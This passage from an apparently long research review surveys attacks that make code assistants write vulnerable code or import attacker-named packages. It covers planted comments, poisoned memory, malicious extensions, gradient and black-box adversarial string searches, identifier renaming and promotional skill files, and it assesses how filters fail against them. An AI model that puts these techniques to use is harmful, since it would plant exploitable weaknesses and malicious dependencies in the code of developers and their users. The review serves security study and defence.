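In this experiment, a model that carries out the comment is also doing what the user asked, because the prompt tells it to complete every marked comment and the comment is the only description of what the function should do. A model that treated the comment as untrusted data would have nothing to write. In the attack Munir and colleagues have in mind, the user makes an ordinary request and the malicious instruction arrives in a separate file. They state that they did not test this arrangement and that their results measure "compliance rather than end-to-end attack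 success".

They also acknowledge that the attack and benign tasks differ in more than the instruction. They did not run the same files with a secure comment instead because they had no matching secure versions, and because their detectors might flag both versions of a file if the exploitable pattern lay in the code around the comment. The second reason also casts some doubt on the reported rates of 77% to 92%, since the detectors may have flagged some files whatever the comment requested. A clean test would need matched files and a check for the specific weakness in each scenario.

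Without such a test, the estimated size of the effect depends on the choice of baseline. *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (Datta, Aljohani and Do, 2025) found that five instruction-tuned code models wrote insecure programs 25% to 33% of the time with no attacker. Measured against that range, the attack rates would be 44 to 67 percentage points higher, instead of 74 to 88. This comparison is rough because the tasks and the detector were different.

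Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, studied the notes that a chat assistant keeps from one session to the next. They told four hosted assistants to remember that the user preferred some insecure practice for ease of debugging. Later, in separate sessions, they gave the assistants the same 194 programming tasks with and without the stored preference. The assistants ran on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested in mid-2025, and Qwen-3.5-Plus and Grok-4.2, tested in spring 2026. The preference raised the share of vulnerable programs by 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points, depending on the assistant and the programming language.

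That is a better estimate of what an instruction adds, although it comes from larger, hosted models and the user supplied the preference. A third party might also be able to supply one. Chen and colleagues point out that ChatGPT can store a "please remember" sentence it finds in a code comment, and the instruction would then affect later sessions without the file. Users would have little warning, because ChatGPT mentioned the stored preference in only 2.3% of its answers and Gemini in 10.3%.

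*Beyond the Payload* (2026) kept the attacker's text separate from the user's request. The text was in a configuration or test file of a code repository where the user asked a coding agent to do an ordinary job. Attack success rates ranged from 0% to 40%. When requests were terse, attacks on the agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, succeeded 40% of the time if the user asked it to run the tests and 5% if the user asked it to fix a bug. For OpenCode, another agent running the same model, the rates were 14.7% and 0%. Each figure comes from only about 40 runs, and these agents use closed models. Still, the results suggest that the user's request and the software around the model both strongly affect how often attacks succeed, and Munir and colleagues varied neither.

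Models seem to rarely refuse outright when the comment merely describes what the code should do. Munir and colleagues saw no refusals in a follow-up test of two tuned models. But models can refuse when the prompt names the weakness. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) told Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct (2024) to rewrite safe code with an SQL injection vulnerability. The 14B model refused every time, the 7B model refused 73% of the time on one dataset and 5% on the other, and the 3B model almost never refused.

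### Direct instructions, hints and insecure examples

An attacker doesn't have to spell out the insecure function. *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators* (Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan, 2026) compared three kinds of planted text in 2,800 trials: direct instructions to use an insecure method, hints that security didn't matter (for instance, calling the code a quick prototype), and examples of insecure code for the model to imitate. The tasks covered five classes of weakness in Python and JavaScript. The models were CodeT5+ with 770 million parameters (2023), CodeLlama-7B (2023), and the versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 available in December 2024.

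| Model | No attack | Direct instruction | Hint | Insecure example | All attacks, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 2.0% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 22.7% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 12.0% | 20% | 0% | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.0% | 100% | 40% | 75% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0.0% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 40.0% |

The main published result is a rise from 3.5% to 37.4%, a factor of 10.7. Both percentages are unweighted averages over the four models, although the two open-weight models had 1,000 trials each and GPT-4 had only 300. Weighting by the number of trials gives a rise from 5.0% to about 31%, a factor of six.

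The figures are also inconsistent, so the rates are approximate at best. Each kind of attack had the same number of trials, so the last column should be the average of the three before it, but it isn't for any model. CodeT5+, for example, is listed at 20% on each kind but 22.7% overall. For CodeLlama-7B, the three attacks average 13.5%, which is barely above its rate without an attack.

Even so, the open-weight models' rates of around 20% are far below the 77% to 92% that Munir and colleagues found. One likely reason is that Del Orbe and colleagues' instructions concerned how to write the code. A model could ignore advice about building a database query and still complete the task, whereas Munir and colleagues' comments defined the task itself. Del Orbe and colleagues also counted only weaknesses in the intended class, and CodeT5+ is a very small model that may often have failed to produce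 usable code. The subtlety of the hints can't be the main reason, since even direct instructions reached only 20% on each of the two open-weight models.

The detectors could explain even more of the gap. Del Orbe and colleagues required at least two of three analysers (Bandit, Semgrep and ESLint) to agree. Bandit checks only Python and they used ESLint for JavaScript, so both Bandit and Semgrep would have had to flag a Python program. Bandit caught 21.4% of the completions that Munir and colleagues counted as vulnerable, so requiring its agreement would have reduced their average attack rate from 85% to about 18%. Del Orbe and colleagues also searched for insecure patterns in the code's structure, which may have recovered some of the missed cases. But both GPT models had rates of 0% without an attack, which also suggests that the detection was strict.

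The two studies differ on whether the planted text's position matters. Del Orbe and colleagues report a success rate of 62.1% for text 10 to 50 tokens before the code to be written, and 22.7% for text at least 300 tokens away. Munir and colleagues moved the comment to the top, middle or bottom of 30 files and found no significant difference, with rates between 80.0% and 86.7% for DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct and between 70.0% and 76.7% for Qwen2.5-Instruct. Both results may be right, because Munir and colleagues used short files and a prompt that directed the model to the marked comment wherever it was. Neither condition holds for a sentence deep in an imported library.

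An attacker who doesn't know which assistant the victim uses also needs the text to work on several models. Del Orbe and colleagues took the prompts that succeeded at least 25% of the time on one model and ran them unchanged on the others. The prompts kept 95% to 100% of their success rate when moved between the two open-weight models, and 65% to 82% when moved from the open-weight models to the GPT models.

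Del Orbe and colleagues add that larger models resisted transferred attacks better, with a correlation of r = 0.47 and p = 0.032. The study has only four models, and the usual test for a correlation computes:

t = r · √( (n − 2) / (1 − r²) )

The correlation is not usable evidence that larger models are safer. With n = 4, t is about 0.75, which gives a p-value of 0.53. Counting all twelve ordered pairs of models as separate observations would lower it to about 0.12, but the pairs are not independent, because each model appears in several. A p-value of 0.032 would require about 21 independent observations. OpenAI has also never published parameter counts for GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4, so half of the model sizes must be estimates.

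### An attacker in the account or the browser

An attacker can also plant text without using a file. In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) consider an ordinary cybercriminal who has stolen the victim's password or tricked the victim into installing a malicious browser extension. The attacker cannot influence the model's training. The victim trusts the generated code, barely reviews it, and sees nothing unusual.

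With a stolen password, the attacker can edit Custom Instructions, a ChatGPT setting whose text the service adds to each of the user's prompts. In June 2025, even changing this setting from a computer on another continent triggered no notification. The extension instead sends a copy of the user's prompt to the attacker's server, where Llama 3.2 3B, an open-weight model from 2024, writes a vulnerable version of the program. The user sees ChatGPT's own answer, but the "copy code" button puts the attacker's version on the clipboard. The attacker therefore doesn't need to steer the victim's model, and uses the open-weight model to produce substitute code that fits whatever the user requested.

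Ryu and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 3B on 13 groups of weaknesses, repeating each prompt three times, and sorted the responses into categories without giving success rates. For three groups, including unrestricted file uploads, GPT-4o wrote vulnerable code without a malicious instruction, so those results can't be attributed to the attack. For others, such as weak encryption keys, a direct instruction was enough. GPT-4o ignored a direct instruction to write code vulnerable to SQL injection, but it did use a faulty input-checking function that the attacker supplied. Sometimes it followed the malicious instruction but warned the user about the result, and the researchers could often suppress or disguise the warning with further instructions. In some cases, Llama 3.2 3B produced vulnerable code more readily. For example, it wrote path traversal weaknesses without a malicious instruction,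 whereas GPT-4o did so only when given a faulty check.

They also watched 21 people, mostly graduate students with security training, complete two programming tasks under attack. Seven of the eight in the Custom Instructions group and ten of the 13 in the extension group submitted code with both injected weaknesses, or 81% overall (95% interval 60% to 92%). Only two participants noticed anything odd, and neither suspected an attack. The study had no control group, so it can't show how often people would have submitted the same weaknesses without an attack. It does suggest that vulnerable code often gets past the user's review, which Munir and colleagues assumed but did not test.

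### Models hardened to write secure code

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three existing methods for making code models write safer code still work when the comments are changed. Sven puts a learned sequence of vectors in front of the prompt to push the model towards secure code. The researchers used it with CodeGen models (2022) of 350 million to 6.1 billion parameters. SafeCoder trains a model further on secure examples, and here the model was CodeLlama-7B. PromSec has GPT-3.5-Turbo repair existing code repeatedly, until an analyser finds nothing wrong or the attempts run out.

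For the main attack, GPT-4o wrote comments hinting at secure practice and then reversed their meaning, so that advice to validate input became advice to skip validation. A second attack reworded the comments as informal questions from a student. The table first gives the share of programs that were secure according to each method's original test, with the Sven figures for CodeGen-2B. It then gives the share that passed unit tests for both function and security on a common set of Python tasks.

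| Method | Original test, no attack | Original test, inverted comments | Unit tests, no attack | Unit tests, inverted comments | Unit tests, student questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sven | 93.7% | 80.6% | 5.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| SafeCoder | 89.0% | 80.6% | 3.0% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| PromSec | 88% | 95% | 13.3% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

Hardening seems to remain fairly effective on the original tests. Inverted comments lowered Sven's score by 13.1 points and SafeCoder's by 8.4, which are small drops compared with the differences in Munir and colleagues' experiment. But the inverted comments were also a weaker attack, because they discouraged precautions without making the weakness the purpose of the function. Tessa and colleagues compared each method with itself before and after the change, so their figures don't show how an ordinary CodeLlama-7B would have done with the same comments.

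Sven also has an opposite set of vectors that pushes the model towards vulnerable code. With these vectors, the inverted comments raised the share of secure programs from 35.2% to 46.3%, when it should have fallen if the model were only following the comments. The comments apparently weakened the effect of both sets of vectors, so at least part of Sven's loss of security probably came from interference with the defence rather than from the model following the comments.

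Even without an attack, the unit tests showed that at most 13.3% of the programs were both working and secure, while the analyser CodeQL rated 64.8% to 98.5% of them secure. Many of those programs didn't run, and broken code rarely contains a recognisable weakness. This also explains PromSec's apparent improvement under attack. With inverted comments, CodeQL rated 99.4% of PromSec's programs secure, but 70.8% did not work. SafeCoder's share of working and secure programs fell only from 3.0% to 2.8%, but this doesn't show resistance to the attack, because the share was already very low.

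Tessa and colleagues also report a stricter rate, which counts a program only if it passes every analyser and the unit tests. This rate is 10.2% for SafeCoder without an attack, more than three times the share that passed the unit tests alone. Adding requirements can't increase the share of programs that pass, so the unit-test figures are the safer guide.

Asking for secure code in the prompt is an easier defence. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with stored preferences, explicit security requirements lowered the share of vulnerable programs by 19.7 to 33.6 percentage points, but also lowered the share of working programs by up to 15.9 points.

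### Screening before and after the model writes

A code assistant could also check the model's completions and block those that look vulnerable. Munir and colleagues tested this with three of their own detectors. The study's vulnerability labels came partly from these same detectors, so the researchers also scored each detector against the results of the remaining ones.

| Screen | Missed, all detectors as reference | Missed, other detectors as reference |
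|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 78.6% | 79.3% |
| Taint analysis | 67.9% | 68.6% |
| Phi-3 as judge | 29.0% | 32.1% |
| All three together | 21.6% | 25.5% |

Phi-3, the best single screen, missed about a third of the vulnerable completions. With an average attack rate of 85%, about 25 to 27 of every 100 attack completions would be vulnerable and still reach the programmer. With all three screens, the figure would be 18 to 22. These are probably underestimates, because a weakness that none of the detectors recognised doesn't count as missed.

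A screen must also let good code through. The five detectors together flagged at most 5.1% of the completions for the benign tasks, so none of the three screens would block more than that. However, those tasks involved little code that the detectors might flag. False alarms could be more common on secure versions of the web handlers, which look much more like the vulnerable ones, but Munir and colleagues had no such versions to test.

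Del Orbe and colleagues screened the planted text as well as the finished code. Their filter looks for phrases such as claims that something is required or appeals to compatibility with older software, and gives more weight to those close to the code that the model is about to write. Checks on the text alone caught 73.3% of the attacks in a test set of 560 trials, and adding checks on the code raised this to 89.1%. The false-alarm rate was 0.3%, or at most two trials. But the test attacks came from the same experiment as those used to set the filter's thresholds, so they probably contained much the same phrases. Del Orbe and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may evade the filter, for example by rewording their comments.

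## How much does optimised text raise the success rate?

The planted instructions described so far were mostly readable sentences, but an attacker can instead have a program search for the text that works best. The result may be a dozen tokens that look like nonsense to a programmer. Yang and colleagues found that optimised text produced the attacker's chosen code in 82% to 87% of attempts on average, compared with 11% to 26% for short handwritten instructions. The search doesn't always add this much. In the experiment by Munir and colleagues, where the comment defined the task, plain comments succeeded in 77% to 92% of attempts. For some weaknesses, a search finds nothing better than a plain instruction.

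### Greedy token search

The best-known search method comes from research on jailbreaks. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, named it greedy coordinate gradient search, or GCG. The attacker first chooses a target, which is a sequence of tokens t₁ … tₘ that the model should write. The program then scores a candidate string s by the probability that the model gives the target when s is part of its input x:

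L(s) = −log P(t₁ … tₘ | x, s) = −Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | x, s, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

This score, the loss, is zero if the model is certain to write the target, and it grows as the target becomes less likely.

The difficulty is deciding which tokens to change. CodeGemma, a family of open-weight code models from 2024, has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, so a string of ten tokens allows about 2.56 million single-token swaps. Running the model on every one would take far too long. The gradient provides a rough estimate of how the loss would change for every possible swap at once. The estimate is only reliable for tiny changes, whereas a swap replaces a whole token, so the program uses it just to draw up a shortlist. One round of the search has four steps:

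1. Compute the gradient of the loss at every position in the string.
2. For each position, list the k tokens that should lower the loss the most according to the gradient.
3. Draw a batch of swaps at random from these lists and run the model on each one to get its true loss.
4. Make the swap with the lowest loss and start the next round.

An earlier method, AutoPrompt, picks one position in advance and considers swaps only there. The difference is small, but with the same number of model runs, GCG made Vicuna-7B, a general chat model from 2023, write 88 of 100 harmful target strings exactly, compared with 25 for AutoPrompt.

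For jailbreaks, Zou and colleagues usually targeted only the opening of an answer, a phrase that agrees to the request, because a model that starts by agreeing tends to continue. Targeting the opening is of little use to an attacker who wants a particular argument in a particular function call. The search then has to make the tokens of that argument likely at the right place in a file the attacker hasn't seen.

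### Aiming at a place in the code

Yang and colleagues adapted the search to this problem in TPIA, their target-specific prompt injection attack. They define a target as a position and the code that should follow it. They build mock files that contain the imports the target needs, some unrelated code, and a line that stops at the target position. They use five samples of unrelated code so that the string doesn't depend on one particular file. In the DES example, the mock file ends partway through the call that sets up the cipher. The programmer has already chosen DES, so the attack only has to influence the choice of mode.

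The search goes through the string one position at a time. At each position it tries the 400 most promising tokens and keeps any swap that lowers the loss. It stops when a full pass changes nothing. For the hardest target, a command that deletes everything on the disk, ten optimised tokens on their own had a success rate of 0%.

A low loss can fail because the program calculates each token's probability as if the model had already written all the target tokens before it. When the model generates freely, it may choose a different first token, and the high probabilities of the later ones then no longer apply. The loss function in TPIA makes this problem worse:

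L = Σᵢ log(1 − P(tᵢ | x, s, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁))

Lower is again better, but a token that is almost certain can lower this sum without limit, so very likely tokens late in the target can offset an unlikely first one. Suppose a target has three tokens (the figures here are invented). String A gives them probabilities of 0.30, 0.95 and 0.95, and string B gives each of them 0.87. The loss is −6.35 for A and −6.12 for B, so the search would choose A. But with sampling, A produces the whole target only 27% of the time, compared with 66% for B. With greedy decoding, A never produces it if some other first token has a probability above 0.30. The GCG loss would rank the two strings correctly (1.31 for A and 0.42 for B) because it is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole target.

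To fix this, Yang and colleagues give the first one or two target tokens more weight. If only the first token gets extra weight, at their default of 1.4 times the others, the weighted sums in the example become −6.49 for A and −6.94 for B, and the search correctly selects B. For the disk-deletion command, strings found without the extra weight succeeded less than 20% of the time, even when their loss was lower than that of strings found with it.

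The other addition is a set of fixed keywords. The program copies one or two harmless-looking tokens from the target position or the target code, such as part of a function's name, and searches only for the rest of the string. Using two keywords instead of one raised the success rate by about ten percentage points. Without keywords, it was hard to get the success rate above 80%, even with longer lists of candidates. Part of the finished string openly refers to the target, so the string is not pure nonsense.

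### Results on three open-weight models

The main test used tasks from five code datasets and covered 31 cases, made up of 13 malicious goals in up to three programming languages each. TPIA used ten optimised tokens and two keywords. The researchers also adapted GCG to code, using 12 tokens without either of their additions, and wrote instructions of fewer than 30 tokens by hand. An attempt counted as successful only if code equivalent to the target appeared in the right place and followed the language's syntax.

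| Model | No attack | Handwritten instruction | Adapted GCG | TPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma-2b (2024) | 12.2% | 18.3% | 44.6% | 82.0% |
| CodeGemma-7b (2024) | 8.4% | 26.2% | 43.4% | 86.6% |
| CodeGeeX2-6b (2023) | 15.0% | 11.2% | 41.9% | 84.9% |

The adapted GCG raised the success rate by 27 to 35 percentage points over the baseline, while TPIA raised it by 70 to 78. The extra weight and the keywords therefore more than doubled the effect of the search. All three models are small and now old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

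Yang and colleagues produced the handwritten text only by filling in brief templates, so the table compares a carefully tuned search with a modest manual effort. A person who tried many wordings might have narrowed the gap. On CodeGeeX2-6b, the handwritten instructions did worse than no attack. Yang and colleagues suspect that some of them pointed to where a weakness might occur without clearly conveying the malicious request, which led the model to write safer code.

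The attack also seemed to work less well when the context was more complex. TPIA succeeded 94% to 98% of the time on the Python tasks in MBPP, the dataset with the shortest and simplest items, but 74% to 83% of the time on the longer, more complex Python tasks in CodeXGLUE.

### Searching without the gradient

An attacker can run a search without gradients. *DeceptPrompt* (Wu, Liu and Xiao, 2023) used only the model's output scores and an evolutionary procedure. It started with harmless background text about who the code was for, which ChatGPT rephrased into 100 versions of ten sentences each. Over 150 rounds, the procedure kept the versions with the lowest loss, exchanged sentences between others, replaced words with synonyms that had done well, and occasionally had ChatGPT paraphrase the text again. The loss had one part for the vulnerable fragment and another for the rest of the code,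 so that it would still work.

Wu and colleagues tested four models from 2023 on 40 tasks. The number of tasks on which the model's code had the intended weakness rose from 0 to 25 for CodeLlama-7B, from 4 to 16 for StarChat-15B, from 4 to 18 for WizardCoder-15B, and from 9 to 20 for WizardCoder-3B. The average rise is 39 percentage points, although the abstract gives 50%. CodeLlama's baseline is zero because they selected tasks on which it had written no vulnerable code. A task counted as a success if any of five answers was vulnerable. Since they ran a separate search for each task, the results are more useful as a worst-case test of a model than as an estimate of what an attacker could plant in advance.

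INSEC, the attack in *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (Jenko, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), needs access only to the model's completions. It uses a single comment for each CWE class. In the paper's scenario, a malicious editor extension inserts this comment into every completion request, directly above the line to be written, without showing it to the user. This gives the attacker much more control over the text's position than planting it in a library would.

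The search starts with several kinds of comment. Some tell the model to use an insecure function or avoid a secure one, some falsely suggest that the user's input has already been cleaned, and some are random tokens. The search then replaces randomly chosen tokens in each comment, measures how often the model writes vulnerable code, and keeps the best 20 comments for the next round. Most of the final comments were only five tokens long.

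Jenko and colleagues found that INSEC's optimised comments raised the share of vulnerable completions by around 50 percentage points on average. For GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, the share rose from 22% to 73%. With comments optimised for each model, it reached 80% for StarCoder-3B and 82% for CodeLlama-7B. The study covered those three models, all from 2023, along with three StarCoder2 models of 3 to 15 billion parameters (2024) and GitHub Copilot as of June 2024. The tasks spanned 16 CWE classes in five programming languages, with 12 tasks per class split equally between training, validation and testing.

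A separate test on ordinary programming tasks measured whether the comment made the models worse at writing working code. The share of correct completions fell by less than 22% of its original value for every model, and hardly at all for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and Copilot. Larger StarCoder2 models kept more of their accuracy than smaller ones. The security tests used different tasks, so we can't tell from these results how many of the vulnerable completions worked.

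INSEC also provides some of the clearest evidence of what the search itself adds. On StarCoder-3B, well-chosen starting comments alone brought the rate of vulnerable code to about 50%, and the search raised it further. The gain varied widely between weaknesses:

- For weak encryption keys, a plain instruction to use a short key already worked every time on CodeLlama-7B, and the search kept it unchanged.
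- For path traversal, the search raised the rate on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct from 65% to 96% by keeping the name of the insecure function and replacing the other tokens.
- For a buffer that is too small for its contents, no starting comment did better than 14% on StarCoder-3B, but the search reached 63% from a random string.

These three cases were chosen as illustrations, but they suggest the search helps most when the attacker can't easily name the insecure choice in a few words.

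### Changing only the names

An attacker can also steer a model without adding a comment. In *XOXO*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rename identifiers, such as variables and functions, in shared code. The program behaves as before, so its tests still pass. When another developer asks a coding assistant for help, the assistant may include the renamed code in the context window. In this scenario, the attacker can commit changes to the project and knows roughly what the developer will request.

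Their search first tries a sample of renamings one at a time. After each, it checks whether the model's answer has become wrong or vulnerable, and otherwise records the model's confidence, which is the average log-probability of the tokens in its answer y to the input c:

α(c) = (1/|y|) · Σₜ log P(yₜ | c, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

If no single renaming works, the program combines them, starting with those that lowered confidence the most, and tests the model after each addition. This order makes sense because Štorek and colleagues found that two renamings that each lower confidence tend to lower it further together. The program repeats the procedure until it succeeds or reaches a query limit. An unguided version tries renamings without using the confidence scores.

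The formula for α contains no target, so the search selects names that lower the model's confidence in its answer rather than names that make a chosen alternative more likely. On HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short Python problems, the attack succeeded if the code failed any test. On CWEval, a security benchmark, the attack succeeded only if the code worked but failed at least one security test. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that the attack spoiled.

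| Model | Search | Any bug, HumanEval+ | Any bug, MBPP+ | Any weakness, CWEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (2024) | Unguided | 43.5% | 73.2% | 23.1% |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | Guided | 81.8% | 40.7% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 (2024) | Unguided | 92.0% | 98.4% | 40.0% |

When confidence scores guided the search, Qwen's rates for bugs were 50.6% on HumanEval+ and 75.4% on MBPP+, so the scores helped only a little. Most of the success seems to come from trying many renamings. The unguided search on Qwen averaged about 500 queries per HumanEval+ problem and 5,900 per CWEval problem. The percentages therefore measure how often the search found at least one harmful renaming, and a typical renaming may do nothing. The CWEval figures are also imprecise, because the benchmark is small and the models solved only 36% to 52% of it before the attack.

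Renaming can still produce a specific weakness. Štorek and colleagues found by experimenting that one small change to the name of a database setting made GitHub Copilot write code vulnerable to SQL injection in repeated sessions. They reported this to GitHub, which has since fixed that case.

*NameTrap* (Chang, Chen et al., 2026) automated the search for names that lead to a chosen CWE class. One coding agent renames the identifiers in an unfinished file to fit a convention associated with the weakness, for example by using names that imply trusted input. A fresh session then completes the file, and two static analysers check the result. This repeats up to ten times, and the attacker publishes the first version that works.

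Six agents running Qwen-3.5-27B (2026) then wrote the chosen weakness in 23% to 56% of their usable outputs. With random new names, the rate was 6% to 20%. With the original files it was zero, but only because Chang and colleagues had discarded every file that produced the weakness in any of ten attempts. Random renaming is therefore the better baseline, and compared with it, the chosen names raised the rate by 13 to 36 percentage points, depending on the agent. The results with random names also suggest that some of the harm from renaming in XOXO could come from disturbing the model in almost any way.

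### Moving the text to another model

Zou and colleagues optimised their strings against the summed loss over several prompts and several open-weight models, so that the strings would also work on models they couldn't run the search on. The strings succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on PaLM 2, but 2.1% on Claude. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models were easier to attack because Vicuna, one of the models used in the search, was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

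A later method had similarly uneven results. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo for a string optimised on Vicuna-7B, but low rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. These are jailbreaks of general chat models, so they may be a poor guide to code completion, where an attacker usually has no refusal to overcome.

Yang and colleagues optimised strings on the code model CodeGeeX2-6b and tried them by hand on two commercial assistants, CodeGeeX and Copilot. The CodeGeeX assistant uses some version of the same model family, while Copilot's model is closed. The first column of figures gives the success rate on CodeGeeX2-6b itself, with tasks from the same benchmarks.

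| Language | CodeGeeX2-6b | CodeGeeX assistant | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| C/C++ | 79.6% | 80.4% | 67.7% |
| Python | 95.0% | 93.3% | 90.4% |
| Java | 80.8% | 71.7% | 74.4% |

The strings' success rate fell by at most 12 percentage points. In one case, a short comment in a helper file led Copilot to suggest the disk-deletion command in the main file. The keywords may account for part of this success, since any model can use a readable reference to the target. These rates come without a baseline for either assistant, so it isn't clear how much the strings raised them.

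Jenko and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct wrote vulnerable code 22% of the time without an attack, 55% with comments optimised on StarCoder-3B, 59% with comments optimised on CodeLlama-7B, and 73% with comments optimised on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct itself. The increase from the transferred comments was thus about 65% to 73% of the increase from the direct attack. Text that promotes packages can also transfer to agents with a different framework and model, according to *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026).

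### Costs, context and filters

Optimising the text takes little computing time or money. On one professional graphics card, TPIA took 30 to 60 minutes for CodeGemma-2b and two to three hours for each of the two larger models. INSEC's search cost at most $5.80 per CWE class on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, and an estimated $6 to $12 on rented hardware for the open-weight models. The search used no gradients, so withholding a model's parameters doesn't prevent this kind of attack. A provider could still make it harder by blocking repeated, similar queries.

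A greater practical obstacle is that the attacker doesn't know what else will be in the context window. INSEC avoids much of this problem because its attacker controls the victim's editor. XOXO assumes that the attacker can reproduce the victim's context well enough to find a renaming that works, and Štorek and colleagues acknowledge that the renaming may not work in a different context. TPIA prepares for unknown context by searching over several mock files, but its lower success on CodeXGLUE suggests that this only partly solves the problem.

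Optimised strings often look strange, which could help a reviewer notice them, but a filter that removes unusual characters would achieve little. Many of INSEC's comments mixed ordinary words with emojis and characters from other writing systems. When Jenko and colleagues limited the search to basic English letters and symbols, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct still produced vulnerable code 73.1% of the time, compared with 72.5% without the limit.

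They also tested a filter based on perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. At the setting that best separated attacked prompts from normal ones, it caught more than 89% of the attacks, but it also blocked so many ordinary requests that the rate of correct completions fell to less than 30% of its previous level. When they relaxed the filter enough to let every ordinary request through, it caught no attacks.

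Adding a comment that asked for secure code lowered INSEC's rate on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct only from 76% to 62%. Deleting all comments would remove INSEC's attack text, but doing so also reduced the models' correct completions on ordinary tasks by about 10%. Deleting comments wouldn't stop TPIA, which can put its string in a variable or a printed message instead. In Yang and colleagues' tests, TPIA's success rate was 6 to 15 percentage points lower with these placements than with a comment.

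Attacks that only change names leave even less for a filter to find. Three AI-based and four static analysers reported none of the targeted weaknesses in the renamed files from *NameTrap*, because the vulnerable code doesn't exist until the victim's agent writes it.

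## Can a model be made to import a package the attacker has named?

An attacker can often get a model to import a package of their choosing, as long as its name appears in text that the model takes as guidance. In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) got Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (2024) to import the chosen package 100% of the time on one set of tasks. Across other models, names and ways of delivering the text, rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Most of that variation comes from how much each experiment's setup favoured the attacker.

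### Why researchers and attackers like package names

A package name is much easier to check for than insecure code. A program can search the import statements, install commands and dependency files in the output for an exact match, whereas judging whether code is insecure takes an analyser, a model or an expert, and they often disagree. If the researchers invented the package name, the model should almost never write it without an attack.

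The name is useful to an attacker because it is easy to claim. Public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript) let anyone with an email address publish under an unused name, and neither reviews first uploads.

A package's import name can differ from its name in the registry. For example, Python programmers install scikit-learn but import it as sklearn. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) corrects an earlier count of invented packages because 26 of the listed names came from correct import statements. This problem doesn't arise with a name the attacker invented if researchers match it exactly.

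### How often models invent packages without an attack

Package hallucination occurs when a model names a software package that does not exist. Churilov measured it in April 2026 by giving five models the same 39,969 Python and JavaScript questions. Hallucinated packages made up 3.6% of package mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.8% for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, and 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. Spracklen and colleagues, whose original study used the same questions on models from 2023 and 2024, found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

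DeepSeek V3.2 was the only open-weight model in the new measurement, so the result doesn't show that smaller open models have improved. DeepSeek's service may also have switched to a newer model during the test. Some small models still do badly. With an ordinary set of instructions, Liu and colleagues found rates of 13% to 32% for Phi-4-mini (2025) and 9% to 15% for Llama-3.1-8B (2024), depending on the questions. The three Qwen2.5-Coder models they tested stayed below 4%.

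These rates cover all invented names together, and the baseline for any particular name is far lower. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned invented names 1,098 times, spread over 605 different names, so a typical name appeared about once in 22,000 responses. Even the 104 names that all five models invented appeared about once in 7,700 responses on average. If an attack gets a chosen name into 20% of responses, the model's ordinary behaviour can account for almost none of them.

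Attackers can exploit hallucinated package names without steering the model. In slopsquatting, they ask a model many questions, register some of the package names it invents and wait for developers to install them. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 invented names had been registered within about six months. At least one of those packages contained malware, but researchers and defenders also reserve such names, so the other registrations aren't necessarily attacks. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware. An attacker who can steer the model chooses the name in advance and doesn't have to rely, as a slopsquatter does, on the model repeating an uncommon mistake.

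### Promoting a package in an agent skill

A skill is a file of instructions, such as a project's conventions and preferred libraries, that a coding agent loads before it works. Developers share skills through marketplaces and public repositories. In the scenario that Liu and colleagues call dependency steering, an attacker publishes a useful skill with an added passage that promotes a package. The passage affects every later request, even though the attacker never sees the user's prompt.

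The paper compared three ways to write the passage. The simplest was direct mention, which recommends the package in a sentence or two or gives a command to install it. The second was an automatic search over prepared options, such as different phrasings, examples and positions in the file, with up to 300 trials. In the third, the paper's own method, a language model wrote a passage in the style of a company compliance rule. Another model scored how fully the target model's response had adopted the package, from a bare mention up to working code. The program summarised what successful passages had in common and stored these summaries as strategies for later attempts.

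The target was a made-up package, awesome_request, meant to replace requests, a popular library for web requests. The targeted hallucination rate is the share of responses that include the target in an import, install command or dependency file. Each cell below gives the rate for direct mention, then for the optimised passage. A language model wrote two of the question sets around popular packages, and the other two came from Stack Overflow.

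| Model | Model-written, all-time | Model-written, last year | Stack Overflow, all-time | Stack Overflow, last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 7.1% → 78.6% | 12.9% → 78.6% | 1.5% → 39.4% | 12.5% → 72.4% |
| Phi-4-mini (2025) | 11.7% → 35.1% | 19.4% → 36.4% | 12.5% → 21.4% | 5.0% → 22.0% |
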